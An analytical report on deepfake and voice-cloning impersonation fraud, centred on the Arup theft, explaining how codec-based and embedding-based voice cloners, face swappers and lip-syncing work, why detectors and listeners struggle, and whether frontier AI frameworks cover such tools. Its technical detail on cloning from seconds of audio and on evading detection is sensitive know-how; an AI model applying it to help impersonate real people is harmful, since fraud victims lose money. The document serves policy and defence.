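# Voice-cloning and deepfake tools outside the scope of frontier AI frameworks

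## The Arup theft and the question it raises

Impersonation fraud means obtaining money by pretending to be a person or body the victim trusts, such as an employer, a relative, a bank or a celebrity. The crime is much older than AI, and a forged letter or plausible email address is often enough to commit it. In recent years, software has also let fraudsters imitate a person's voice and appearance. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to generate new speech that sounds like them. A deepfake is audio, image or video made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Both often come from small programs built only for that purpose. Safety policies and laws for the most advanced AI mostly concern the largest general-purpose models, so they may not cover this kind of crime at all.

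The best-known example is the January 2024 theft of about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) from the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm. It is a useful first case, partly because the version most people have heard differs from the police account.

### How the money left

The main official account is the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply of 26 June 2024 from the Secretary for Security, Tang Ping-keung, to a legislator's question. Tang did not name the company, but Arup had already identified itself in May, as the South China Morning Post reported in *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

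The theft began with a phishing email impersonating the chief financial officer (CFO) at the firm's UK head office. It invited a finance employee in Hong Kong to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Global News' *Company out $35M after scammers stage video call with deepfake CFO, coworkers* reports that he had a "moment of doubt" about the email, but that the video conference dispelled it.

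On the call, someone who looked and sounded like the CFO told the employee to move money. According to The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting*, the fraudsters had billed the call as an "encrypted trading meeting", and investment instructions took up most of it. The "CFO" then ended the meeting on a pretext. Further payment instructions arrived by instant message, and the employee authorised transfers to five local bank accounts. The press reported 15 transfers over about a week. The fraud was discovered only when the employee contacted the UK head office. Police received a report on 29 January, according to the Hong Kong news site HKFP.

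Nobody appears to have broken into Arup's computers. The firm's chair, Jerome Frost, wrote in *Creating Sustainable Futures*, its annual report for the year to March 2024, that criminals had used "fake voice, signatures and images" and that the attack did not affect the firm's networks. The published police statements do not mention signatures. Frost did not elaborate, but the detail suggests that forged paperwork also supported the payment requests.

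The week's delay may have cost Arup a lot of money. Yang (2024), in *Deepfake video scams prompt police warning*, described a smaller fraud in Xi'an, China, where a finance employee sent 1.86 million yuan after a video call with a deepfake of her boss. She called her real boss after the transfer, and the police and banks saved 1.56 million yuan.

### A recording, and what nobody has established

Retellings of the Arup case usually describe a live meeting in which an employee talks with a group of artificial colleagues, which is more impressive than what Tang described. This version goes back to a police briefing on 4 February 2024. Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’* quotes the acting senior superintendent Baron Chan as saying that "everyone you see is fake". Four days later, the Macao Judiciary Police's *Beware of Artificial Intelligence Scam* (2024) warned the public about a meeting with a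 false CFO and false finance staff. Prakash's *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (2024) describes a video call with deepfakes of the CFO and other staff and does not mention a recording. Yang went further, writing that the employee had "interacted" with the supposed executives.

According to Tang's reply, the police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the conference in advance, from public video clips and the voice of the officer they were impersonating, and that the employee and the fraudster never interacted during it. Chan had already said at the February briefing, as HKFP reported, that the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue, and that the fraudsters had found their material on YouTube. The remark that everyone on the screen was fake is compatible with that, but many retellings repeat it without mentioning that the videos were pre-recorded. *Deep sham*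 (Chen and Hu, 2024) describes the employee as believing he was talking to his colleagues, but a few paragraphs later it describes the conference as pre-recorded, which would have made a conversation impossible.

A recording can pass for a meeting if the victim has little chance to speak. The Standard reported that the fraudsters asked the employee only for a brief self-introduction and posed as senior executives too busy to interrupt. A recorded request for an introduction, followed by a pause, works whatever the other person says. In a separate article in The Standard, Senior Inspector Tyler Chan of the police cyber security bureau said the approach suits companies in particular because subordinates generally do not interrupt their supervisors, and a boss who leaves straight after giving orders allows no time for clarifying questions. The police described much the same technique in a case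 from May 2024. In that case, Tang wrote, a fraudster apparently played altered public footage during a video conference of nearly 30 minutes and obtained almost HK$4 million from another company.

A live fake has to generate the false face and voice on the spot, in response to the victim. Fang Yu, a researcher at the China Computer Federation whom Yang quoted, suggested asking a caller to wave a hand in front of their face, because the movement disturbs real-time face-swapping software. The makers of a recording can use slower software and discard bad takes, but any unexpected question exposes them. The Arup theft, as the police described it, is therefore evidence that a prepared fake and a well-managed victim were enough to steal HK$200 million in early 2024, but not that fraudsters could then run a convincing live meeting with several false participants.

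The police account also calls for some caution. Tang reported what the police "believed" while their investigation was still open, and no forensic analysis of the video has been published. The finding covers only the group conference, but The Standard and Global News reported that the fraudsters also used one-on-one video calls, either with the victim or with other Hong Kong staff. Tang's reply does not mention these calls, and it is unknown whether they were live, recorded or partly faked.

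The accounts also disagree on how many people the fraudsters faked. RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that the employee was the only real person present and that the scammers had created the others from genuine past online conferences. The Standard's fuller article puts the employee in a meeting with four to six others, including people he recognised from the head office's finance department. Global News reports that "a few outsiders" appeared alongside the colleagues and the CFO. The Standard's other article identifies the CFO's speech as the deepfake. It also says police found that other employees at the company received instructions to attend, which is hard to reconcile with a single real participant. Tang's reply refers to one "impersonated officer".

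These versions may be closer than they look. Footage of a real past meeting would show several familiar faces even if the fraudsters had fabricated only the CFO's speech. Chan's description suggests this, since he believed the fraudster had downloaded videos and then "used artificial intelligence to add fake voices". Yang, however, described real people's faces superimposed on fraudulent footage, which is a different operation and needs a different tool. It therefore remains unclear whether the Arup fraudsters swapped any faces or relied mainly on cloned speech.

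Neither the police nor Arup has publicly named the software used, and press accounts do not identify it. Police had arrested no one when they described the case in February 2024, and no arrest for the theft has come to light since. In December 2024 the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ21*, another written reply to a legislator, reported 27 arrests in a different deepfake case, involving a syndicate that used online dating to sell cryptocurrency investments.

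The stolen money seems to be gone, as Arup has not announced that it recovered any. Arup (2024) put the fraud and its associated costs at £25.4 million. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* converts the stolen HK$200 million to £20 million, so the other costs, which Arup did not itemise, would be roughly £5 million. Arup described the incident as resolved in its accounts for the year to March 2025 and recorded no further exceptional cost, according to Building's *Accounts show firm has shelled out more than £43m on cost-cutting*. "Resolved" may mean only that the firm has finished accounting for the loss.

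### Frontier models and specialised generators

Large cases have continued since. In the biggest single fraud in Hong Kong in the first nine months of 2025, scammers used a deepfake to impersonate a victim's acquaintance and took HK$145 million from the victim, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, reported US charges in November 2026 against three people over a scheme that used fake voices and video of executives and lawyers. However, Hong Kong police recorded no deepfake-related scams from January to May 2026, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026).

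Over the same period, governments and AI companies have developed rules for dangerous AI that focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, from writing software to summarising a contract. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. Laws often define frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because operations are easier to count than abilities are to measure.

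A frontier framework is a developer's published policy, or a law or code, that requires developers to assess and limit severe risks from frontier models. Frameworks typically divide those risks into hazard categories, such as cyber offence or biological weapons, and set tests and safeguards for each. Broadly, a developer tests whether its model could give real help to someone planning that kind of harm. If it could, the developer has to add protections, restrict access or delay release.

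A specialised generator is a model or program that produces one kind of output, such as speech in a chosen voice or a swapped face. It may be unable to write an email, plan a theft or hold a conversation. It can also be small, and in some cases anyone can download it and run it on their own computer, where its developer cannot see how it is used. A framework that applies only above a certain level of general capability or training compute will tend to miss it, however convincing its output is.

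If the fraudsters in the Arup case made the false video with a specialised generator, they could have done so even if every developer of a frontier model had followed its own framework perfectly. If they used a general-purpose model, a safeguard on that model might have stopped them, or they might have switched to another tool. Nobody has named the software, so it is impossible to tell from this case which of these possibilities is true, and any general answer has to come from wider evidence about how fraudsters work.

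The theft raises the question of how far impersonation fraud depends on specialised generators. A fraud can involve a deepfake without needing it. The Arup employee distrusted the email but stopped doubting after the video, which is fairly strong evidence that the video did something an email could not. But the fraudsters also relied on a false email, instant messages, Frost's forged signatures and an employee who could send HK$200 million without anyone phoning London to check. Many thefts from companies need only things like these. If cloned voices and faces are used in only a small share of losses, or if the criminals would have succeeded without them, controls on the generators would save little money even if they worked.

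The other question is whether a hazard category for general-purpose models can help developers name, measure and reduce the risk. A developer can easily add fraud or impersonation to its list of dangers. Measuring the risk is harder, because tests on the developer's own model show only what that model adds to a fraud, perhaps a better script or a message in fluent Cantonese. They do not cover a voice-cloning program that somebody else distributes. Reducing the risk is harder still if the fraudster does not need the frontier model. The case for such a category rests mainly on the possibility that general-purpose models will replace specialised generators. A model that can speak in any voice it has heard would itself be a cloning tool, and its developer could test and restrict it.

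## How voices and faces are cloned

Ordinary text-to-speech software, such as that used in satellite navigation, turns written words into speech in a voice its developer chose. Voice cloning software also starts from text, but it uses a recording of a particular person to imitate their voice. Voice conversion software starts from speech, making a person talking into a microphone sound like somebody else. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) treats these as three technologies with different designs. A fraudster can type the words for cloning software to say, but voice conversion requires someone to speak them.

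### From a short recording to new speech

To produce a convincing synthetic voice, developers used to train systems on dozens of hours of recordings from one speaker or hundreds of hours from several, and the results were much worse for anyone outside the training data, according to *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced VALL-E, a Microsoft system that could imitate a speaker it hadn't been trained on from a three-second recording.

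VALL-E applies language modeling to speech. A language model is trained to predict the next token in a sequence, where tokens are usually words or fragments of words. The same method works for sound if the sound is first broken into a manageable number of tokens. Raw digital audio is far too detailed, because each sample can take any of 65,536 values and the audio in VALL-E has 24,000 samples per second.

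Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a neural codec, a program that compresses audio for transmission and then reconstructs it. The codec reduces each second of sound to 75 frames and describes each frame with eight codes, each from a list of 1,024. Ten seconds of speech becomes a grid of 750 by 8 numbers, about one sixty-fourth of the original data. The first code gives a rough version of the frame, and each later code corrects some of the remaining error. The early codes carry broad properties such as who is speaking, and the later ones add fine detail.

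To clone a voice, the codec first turns the three-second sample into codes. VALL-E receives these codes, along with the words of the sample and the new text, both written as phonemes (units of pronunciation). It then predicts the next codes. Because the sequence so far is a recording of one person, the most likely continuation is the same person saying the new words. The codec's decoder converts the predicted codes into a sound wave.

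In symbols, let x be the phonemes, S the codes of the sample and C the codes of the new speech, with c₁ to c₈ as the eight layers of C and s₁ as the first layer of S. The model estimates

p(C | x, S) = p(c₁ | x, s₁) × p(c₂ | c₁, x, S) × … × p(c₈ | c₁, …, c₇, x, S)

One network generates the first layer frame by frame, which lets the length and pace of the speech vary with the speaker. A second network generates each remaining layer for all frames at once, which is much faster.

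Researchers call this method "zero-shot" because the model needs no further training to copy a new voice. Wang and colleagues found that VALL-E also kept the emotion of the sample and the acoustics of the room, so a sample from an angry voicemail would tend to produce angry speech that sounds like a voicemail.

VALL-E (2023) was trained on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people, while existing systems used at most 600 hours. In its developers' tests, listeners rated its output as more natural than that of the best earlier zero-shot system and much closer to the target speaker's voice. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes the model's successor as the first zero-shot system to reach human parity.

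Other cloners represent the speaker more compactly, as a fixed-length list of numbers called a speaker embedding. A separate small network, the encoder, computes the embedding from the recording. Developers train the encoder to give similar lists for two recordings of the same person and dissimilar lists for recordings of different people. The cloner then generates speech to fit both the text and the embedding. Speaker verification systems, which check whether a caller is who they claim to be, use the same embedding technique.

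Both methods are in current use, and some systems offer a choice. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute et al., 2026) compared them in a single model, automatically scoring how closely the output matched the speaker on a scale from 0 to 100. The embedding, a list of 192 numbers, scored 81.2 and the audio codes scored 69.8. Most of the gap came from recordings made in everyday conditions, where the scores were 77.3 and 58.1. A fraudster using a video from social media would probably have this kind of recording. Audio codes, however, preserve more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation.

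### Current open-weight cloners

Several recent voice cloners are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without the developer's involvement. Alibaba's Qwen team released one family of these models in January 2026 and described it in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026). Zyphra, a San Francisco company, released ZONOS2 in June 2026 and the much smaller ZONOS3-Mini in November.

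| Model | Parameters | Training audio | Recording of the target | Delay before the first sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS (small) | 0.6 billion | over 5 million hours | 3 seconds | 97 milliseconds, hardware unnamed |
| Qwen3-TTS (large) | 1.7 billion | over 5 million hours | 3 seconds | 101 milliseconds, hardware unnamed |
| ZONOS3-Mini | 886 million, of which 100 million are active at a time | 6.1 million hours | 1 to 60 seconds in training | 85 milliseconds on a data-centre chip; under 450 on a MacBook Air; under 800 on a Pixel 9 phone |

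The amount of training audio has grown about a hundredfold since VALL-E. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) report in *ZONOS2 Technical Report* that Zyphra expanded its training audio from 200,000 hours for the previous version to more than 6 million for ZONOS2, and the model from 1.6 billion parameters to 8 billion. ZONOS3-Mini was trained on the same data but has about a ninth as many parameters as ZONOS2. It makes only slightly more pronunciation errors and matches the target speaker more closely.

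Much of the speed comes from better compression. VALL-E predicted 75 frames in sequence for each second of speech, while the faster of the two Qwen3-TTS designs predicts 12.5 and ZONOS3-Mini predicts 15. As a result, a model of this kind can generate speech in real time on a phone. The smallest version of ZONOS3-Mini that met Zyphra's quality thresholds takes up 0.66 gigabytes.

ZONOS3-Mini's parameter count leaves out the full codec, which has 1.99 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model that predicts the speech. Clark and colleagues also released a smaller decoder, with 144 million parameters, for phones and laptops. Even with the full codec, the system is small. The other open systems they compare it with range from 0.5 billion to 35 billion parameters, and all but one have 8 billion or fewer.

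Their quality scores should be read more cautiously. Clark and colleagues checked intelligibility by having speech-recognition software transcribe the output. The software got 6.7% of the words wrong on average, compared with 9.5% for recordings of real people. The clones also scored 81.2 for similarity to the target, while a second genuine recording of the same person scored 73.8. A clone cannot be more like a person than that person is, so the score seems to measure closeness to one particular recording, whereas a real person's voice varies from day to day. The developers had also used the same scoring software to fine-tune the model, which probably raised its scores. These results show that the clones are intelligible and close to the target, but only experiments with listeners can show whether they fool anyone.

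The developer needs the millions of hours of audio only once, to train the model. Someone who downloads the finished model can clone a voice with a few seconds of the target's speech and an ordinary computer, without going through the consent checks that some commercial services run.

### Language models that produce sound

Many recent voice cloners are the same kind of machine as a chatbot. VALL-E is a language model whose output tokens represent sound. Qwen3-TTS is even closer to a chatbot, since the Qwen team built it on its existing Qwen3 text models. It can produce a voice from a description in ordinary words, an ability that the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* attributes partly to the text comprehension inherited from Qwen3.

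ZONOS3-Mini also uses methods from language models. It is a mixture of experts, a design common in large text models that activates only part of the network for each token. After the main training, Clark and colleagues had the model produce several versions of each sentence and trained it to prefer the better ones. Chatbot developers use the same procedures to make answers more helpful.

"Specialised" therefore describes a model's purpose more than its architecture. Qwen3-TTS turns supplied text into speech, while a chatbot can write the text, summarise a contract or correct a spreadsheet. A rule that identified voice cloners by their architecture would catch many harmless text models and miss cloners that work differently, such as diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until speech remains.

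The small size of these models also matters under laws that go by training compute.

### Changing a live speaker's voice

A voice converter has to separate what someone says from who is saying it. In the typical design that Sun and colleagues describe, one component extracts the linguistic content of the original speech and another extracts its pitch. A conversion model combines these with an embedding of the target speaker, and a vocoder turns the result into sound.

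The actor supplies the words and the timing, so a converter can handle interruptions, jokes and unexpected questions as well as the actor can. A text-to-speech cloner can take part in a live call only if somebody types the replies or another program writes them. Most of the delay comes from writing the reply, because current models take only a tenth of a second to produce the first sound.

According to Sun and colleagues, voice converters usually transfer the timbre and average intonation of the target's voice but do not reliably reproduce an accent. A fraudster in one country who imitates a finance director in another may therefore have the director's voice but the wrong accent. In a live conversation, the converter can work only with what the actor has already said, and waiting for more speech improves the result but adds delay. The best-sounding designs have tended to be the slowest. Diffusion-based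 converters, for example, process the sound in several passes, although researchers have found ways to reduce the number.

### Swapped faces, altered lips and generated video

Several techniques can produce fake video of a real person, and they require different amounts of genuine footage. Face swapping puts the target's face on somebody else's head, while reenactment changes the movements of the target's own face. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) distinguishes both from full synthesis, in which the software invents a face that belongs to nobody. An invented face is of little use for impersonating a particular executive, but newer video generators can also animate a whole scene from a photograph of a real person.

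The classic face swapper contains an encoder and two decoders. The encoder reduces a picture of a face to a short description of its pose and expression. One decoder learns to rebuild the performer's face from such descriptions, and the other learns to rebuild the target's. During a swap, the program gives the description of the performer's face to the target's decoder, which draws the target's face with the performer's expression. The program then blends the new face into the original frame. Newer swappers can work from a single photograph of the target because their developers have already trained them on many other people. Newer voice cloners need only a few seconds of speech for much the same reason.

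Lip-syncing is a narrower form of reenactment. The software redraws the mouth and the area around it in existing footage of the target, frame by frame, to match a new soundtrack. The rest of the picture is genuine, including the office, the clothes and the head movements. Combined with voice cloning, lip-syncing can turn a recorded interview into a video of the same person giving payment instructions. The police described the Arup video as downloaded footage with fake voices added, which would fit either lip-syncing or plain dubbing, since a small or blurred picture on a video call may hide lips that do not match.

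For years, most of these programs relied on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes while a second tries to tell them from real pictures, and each improves by competing with the other. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey by Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026), notes that diffusion models have since overtaken adversarial networks on many image and video tasks.

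Full video generators increasingly produce sound along with the picture, which brings them close to voice cloning. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) started with a generator that gave users no control over whose voice spoke. They added one layer to the part that produces audio. The layer's values started at zero, so it had no effect until training changed them. After fairly short extra training, the model could generate speech in a voice taken from a brief recording.

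The adapted video generator was compared with five dedicated voice cloners on 674 combinations of speaker and text, covering 30 speakers. Its version with 5 billion parameters came closest to the target voices, according to three separate speaker-recognition programs. These scores are also automatic, so they do not establish that people would find the voices more convincing. The experiment shows that turning a general video generator into a voice cloner may take little work. Anyone who has the parameters of such a model could in principle make the same change after its release.

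### Recorded and live video

Software that produces a live deepfake has to keep up with the camera. At 25 frames per second, it has 40 milliseconds to find the face in each frame, draw the new one and blend it in. If it falls behind, the picture freezes or the lips drift out of sync with the voice. Somebody preparing a recording can take a minute over each frame, so they can use larger models, including diffusion models that refine each picture many times.

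Generators are also inconsistent. One sentence can sound perfect, and the next can contain an odd click or stress the wrong syllable. The caller can't redo a bad sentence on a live call, so the victim sees and hears every mistake.

Live video is also harder to control because the performer may turn sideways, and the software has few pictures of the target in profile. Fang Yu's hand-waving test relies on a similar weakness. Xavier suggests that an impostor who can fake a voice on the phone would find it much harder to keep up a false identity on live video. He offers no measurements, but these technical weaknesses support his suggestion.

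Live face swapping is still possible despite these problems, and faster hardware will make it easier. For now, a fraudster who wants a live conversation will find a voice call easier because there is no video to fake, and ZONOS3-Mini shows that generating the voice no longer requires a powerful computer.

### Can listeners tell?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested 604 people on clones of 220 American speakers. They made each clone from two short recordings of the speaker, using ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offered instant cloning from $5 a month.

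About half of the listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial. The median listener answered "same" every time when both clips were genuine recordings of one speaker, 83% of the time when one clip was a clone of the speaker, and 11% of the time when the clips came from two people with similar voices.

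The other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They identified 60.8% of the clones correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They also labelled about a third of the real voices as artificial, so some of their success with clones may reflect a tendency to call any voice artificial. Barrington and colleagues note that earlier experiments found accuracy of 70% to 80%, but those experiments had not used the best commercial software.

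*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found even less difference between cloned and real voices. The researchers cloned 40 human voices from about four minutes of speech each, then had 50 British listeners label single sentences as human or AI-generated. The listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 0.10 on a statistical measure of how well they could tell the two apart, where zero means not at all.

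The same study included voices that ElevenLabs had generated without copying a real person. A separate group of 50 listeners called only 41% of these human, compared with 81% of the genuine recordings. Copies of real people were therefore more convincing than invented voices. The genuine recordings were identical in both experiments, but listeners called only 62% of them human when the fakes were good clones. Lavan and colleagues suspected that listeners had begun to doubt their own judgement, so they ran a third experiment with all three kinds of voice together. Listeners called 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices human.

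How far these results apply to fraud is uncertain. The listeners did not know the speakers, whereas a fraud victim often knows the imitated voice, which probably makes a clone easier to detect. On the other hand, listeners in an experiment concentrate on the voice, while someone who thinks their daughter has been in a car crash is not listening for odd intonation. Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from every clip, real or cloned, and regenerated faulty clips. This may have removed some useful clues, though a fraudster preparing a recording could do much the same.

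Barrington and colleagues found that people did better with longer clips and with spontaneous speech. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for sentences read from a script and 77% for unscripted answers. The team suggests keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The longer clips were mostly the unscripted ones, and the follow-up could not separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity. Neither research team tested a conversation. Both used voices from 2024 or earlier, so listeners would probably find today's clones harder to spot.

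### Can detection software tell?

Automatic detectors look for traces that generators leave in the sound, including ones that people cannot hear. In *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading detectors against a range of generators, one pair at a time. They give the number of generators as 17 in their summary but report results for 15. Only three of the 15 can clone a chosen voice. Three others read text in a stock voice, and the remaining nine are vocoders, which Mao and colleagues used to rebuild existing recordings.

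They measured performance mainly by the equal error rate. A detector gives each clip a score, and its operator chooses the score that triggers an alarm. A stricter setting catches more fakes but also flags more genuine speech. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine clips flagged. A rate of zero is perfect, and 50% is no better than chance.

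The best detector had an equal error rate below 1% against some of the older vocoders. The lowest error rate against YourTTS, a small cloner from 2022, was 5.5%. The lowest rates against the two newer cloners, MaskGCT-TTS and FireRedTTS-1S, were 24.9% and 30.9%. Both are built around neural codecs, as VALL-E is. Several detectors did worse than chance against these two, meaning they tended to rate the clones as more genuine than the real recordings.

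An error rate of 25% would make a detector almost useless for screening telephone calls. If one of a thousand calls used a cloned voice, the detector would flag about 250 genuine callers and have a one in four chance of missing the clone.

No detector was best against every generator. The one that did best against YourTTS and MaskGCT-TTS performed close to chance on Matcha-TTS, a small text-to-speech model that uses a different method. A bank that chose its detector based on one benchmark could be very vulnerable to fakes from a generator that the benchmark left out.

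However, Mao and colleagues used all eight detectors as their developers supplied them, trained on a 2019 collection of fake speech that included no output from modern codec-based cloners. The results are good evidence that old detectors fail on new generators, but weaker evidence that the new generators are undetectable. Mao and colleagues cite other research in which retraining on codec-generated speech made detectors more robust. Hatami and colleagues report the same pattern for faces, where detectors trained on images from generative adversarial networks do worse on images from diffusion models.

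One advantage of open-weight release is that detector makers can download a new cloner and generate as many training examples as they like. However, they can do this only once the cloner is public, when fraudsters can download it too.

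## What it means for a fraud to depend on a generator

People who say that a fraud "relied on" a deepfake may mean that the criminals used one, that they would have failed without it, or that no other method would have worked. These claims need different evidence, so a case that supports one may not support the others.

### Presence, necessity and replaceability

A generator was present in a fraud if the criminals used its output at any stage. The best evidence is a copy of the fake that an expert has examined, although a confession or software on a seized computer would also be enough. A victim's memory that the voice sounded right is much weaker evidence, because a good human mimic could also have fooled them.

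A generator was necessary if the same attempt would have failed with the generated material taken out and nothing put in its place. Nobody can rerun a fraud, so the evidence is always indirect. One piece of evidence is that the victim resisted before encountering the fake and gave in afterwards. With enough attempts, investigators could also compare success rates with and without the generated material. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in 100 employees pay after a forged email, and 5 in 100 pay after the same email and a call in a cloned voice. If the call puts off nobody who would have paid anyway, the clone was necessary in three of the five successful frauds, although it was present in all five. Real figures are hard to find because criminals do not publish their failures.

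The sudden loss of a tool can also show whether a fraud depended on it. Swissinfo's *Fake authority scams fall 75% in Switzerland* describes calls from fraudsters posing as the police or other Swiss authorities. The country's cyber security office received more than 400 reports of these calls a month from January to June. In July, a measure against foreign calls that display false Swiss numbers took effect, and reports fell below 100. This is fairly good evidence that most of the calls needed a false number, though one month is a short period and the callers may have found another method since. A similar test for voice cloning would require the cloning tools to disappear suddenly, which is unlikely when anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model.

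A generator was replaceable if the criminals could have got the same result with something else, at a cost and risk they would have accepted. Evidence for this consists of similar frauds that succeeded by other means, along with a rough idea of the money and skill those means required. A generator can be both necessary and replaceable, just as a burglar may need a crowbar to open a particular door but can use any crowbar.

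Whether safeguards could have prevented a fraud also depends on what the fraudster could have used instead. If another cloning program would have worked equally well, one developer's safeguards would not have prevented the fraud, but a restriction on all cloning programs might have. Even that restriction would not have stopped it if a human actor could have done the job equally well. Marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what was already possible without it, therefore depends on the best available substitute.

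### The stages of an impersonation fraud

*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* (Bateman, 2020) divides a voice-clone fraud into four steps. The criminal researches an organisation and collects samples of a trusted person's voice, clones the voice, calls a colleague of that person, and manipulates the colleague into releasing money or data. These steps trace how the generator is used, whereas tracing the money shows what else a fraud needs.

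Impersonation fraud has six stages, which can overlap. The criminals choose a target, often someone with authority to make payments, and make first contact. They offer proof of identity, meaning whatever persuades the victim that they are who they claim to be. They give instructions about the amount, the account and usually the need for secrecy. The victim makes the payment, which has to get past any checks by the employer and the bank. The criminals then launder the money by moving it through further accounts until it is hard to trace or recover.

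The table applies the three tests to the Arup theft.

| Stage | What the fraudsters used | Generator present? | Necessary? | Replaceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Unknown | No evidence | No evidence | Research by hand would do |
| First contact | Email | Unknown whether a language model wrote it | No, a person could have written it | Yes, by a human writer |
| Proof of identity | Recorded video conference | Yes, according to the police | Probably, since the employee had doubted the email | By another generator, almost certainly; by a human performer, perhaps |
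| Instructions | The conference, then instant messages | In the conference; unknown in the messages | Probably not, once the employee believed the CFO was real | Yes, by typed messages |
| Payment | The employee's authority to make transfers | No evidence | No | Not applicable |
| Laundering | Five local accounts to receive the money; later movements unknown | No evidence | No | Not applicable |

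The forged signatures that Arup's chair mentioned may belong to the instructions or the payment, and nobody has said how the fraudsters made them.

The generator therefore mattered mainly at one stage, but a fraud has to succeed at every stage. The fraudsters needed bank accounts as much as the video. Accounts and telephone numbers can also often be traced to a person. In April 2026, fraudsters obtained about US$36 million by inventing a company acquisition. The Singapore Police Force (2026) arrested two people who had helped open a corporate bank account to receive the money. In another Singapore scheme, which used a deepfake video conference, the first three people charged were suspected of offences involving SIM cards.

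### How strong the evidence of a generator is

The second scheme provides unusually good evidence that a generator was present. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), the victim received a WhatsApp message from an account showing a photograph of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, inviting him to a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. An email asked for urgent funding connected with the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. It included a letter of guarantee, apparently signed by the prime minister, which promised repayment within 15 business days. The victim signed a non-disclosure agreement, attended a Zoom conference and then transferred at least S$4.9 million.

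The police later obtained footage of the conference. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a call whose apparent participants included Singapore's president, the Canadian foreign minister and representatives of BlackRock. The speech did not match the speakers' lips, and all of it came through one account. The background was distorted, and part of the Zoom logo was hidden. The police concluded that the fraudsters had put false speech over recorded video and altered some portions with AI.

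A human mimic dubbing real footage would also produce mismatched lips and a single source of sound, so those two signs don't show that a generator was used. The distorted picture is better evidence of AI, and the police had the footage itself to examine.

The evidence is much weaker in the best-known early case. In March 2019, the head of a British energy firm took a call from someone he believed was the chief executive of its German parent company. The caller told him to pay €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) attributes the account to Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes. The victim had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. Kirsch believed the criminals had used commercial software. He had tried one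 such product on his own voice and found the result realistic.

His experiment showed only that software could have produced the voice. Nobody had recorded the call, and the insurer did not know which program the criminals might have used, according to the NZ Herald. The police investigation ended with no suspects identified. Bateman points out that skilled impersonators can mimic voices without AI, and The Wall Street Journal mentions splicing together old recordings, though that would probably take many hours of audio. Bateman wrote in July 2020 that the criminals had "apparently" used cloning. A month later, an article from the Carnegie Endowment (2020), the think tank that had published his paper, stated it as fact. The case is still a useful example of telephone fraud, but it is doubtful proof that criminals were already using voice cloning to steal from companies in 2019.

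There is similar doubt about whether an attempted fraud against Ferrari in July 2024 used a generator. An executive received WhatsApp messages and then a call from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, relied on people familiar with the episode, who described a convincing voice with Vigna's southern Italian accent and a faintly mechanical intonation. Ferrari declined to comment. The intonation suggests a synthetic voice, but Barrington and colleagues found that people often mistake real voices for artificial ones. The accent is also inconclusive, because someone speaking into a voice converter would probably have needed the right accent already, as would a mimic.

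In two other cases, the police have reported a deepfake but published less about how they know. In the theft of nearly HK$4 million in Hong Kong in May 2024, the Hong Kong Government said only that investigators believed a deepfake was used. In Singapore in March 2025, fraudsters impersonated a multinational's chief executive and others on Zoom. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) attributes the impersonation to deepfake technology without describing any analysis of the video. Both statements are probably right, since the methods resemble those in the 2026 footage, but outsiders cannot check them.

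### Whether the victims would have paid anyway

Of these cases, Arup is the strongest evidence that a fraud needed a generator, because the deepfaked video conference ended the employee's doubts. The published accounts of the other successful frauds do not describe a fake overcoming a victim's doubts.

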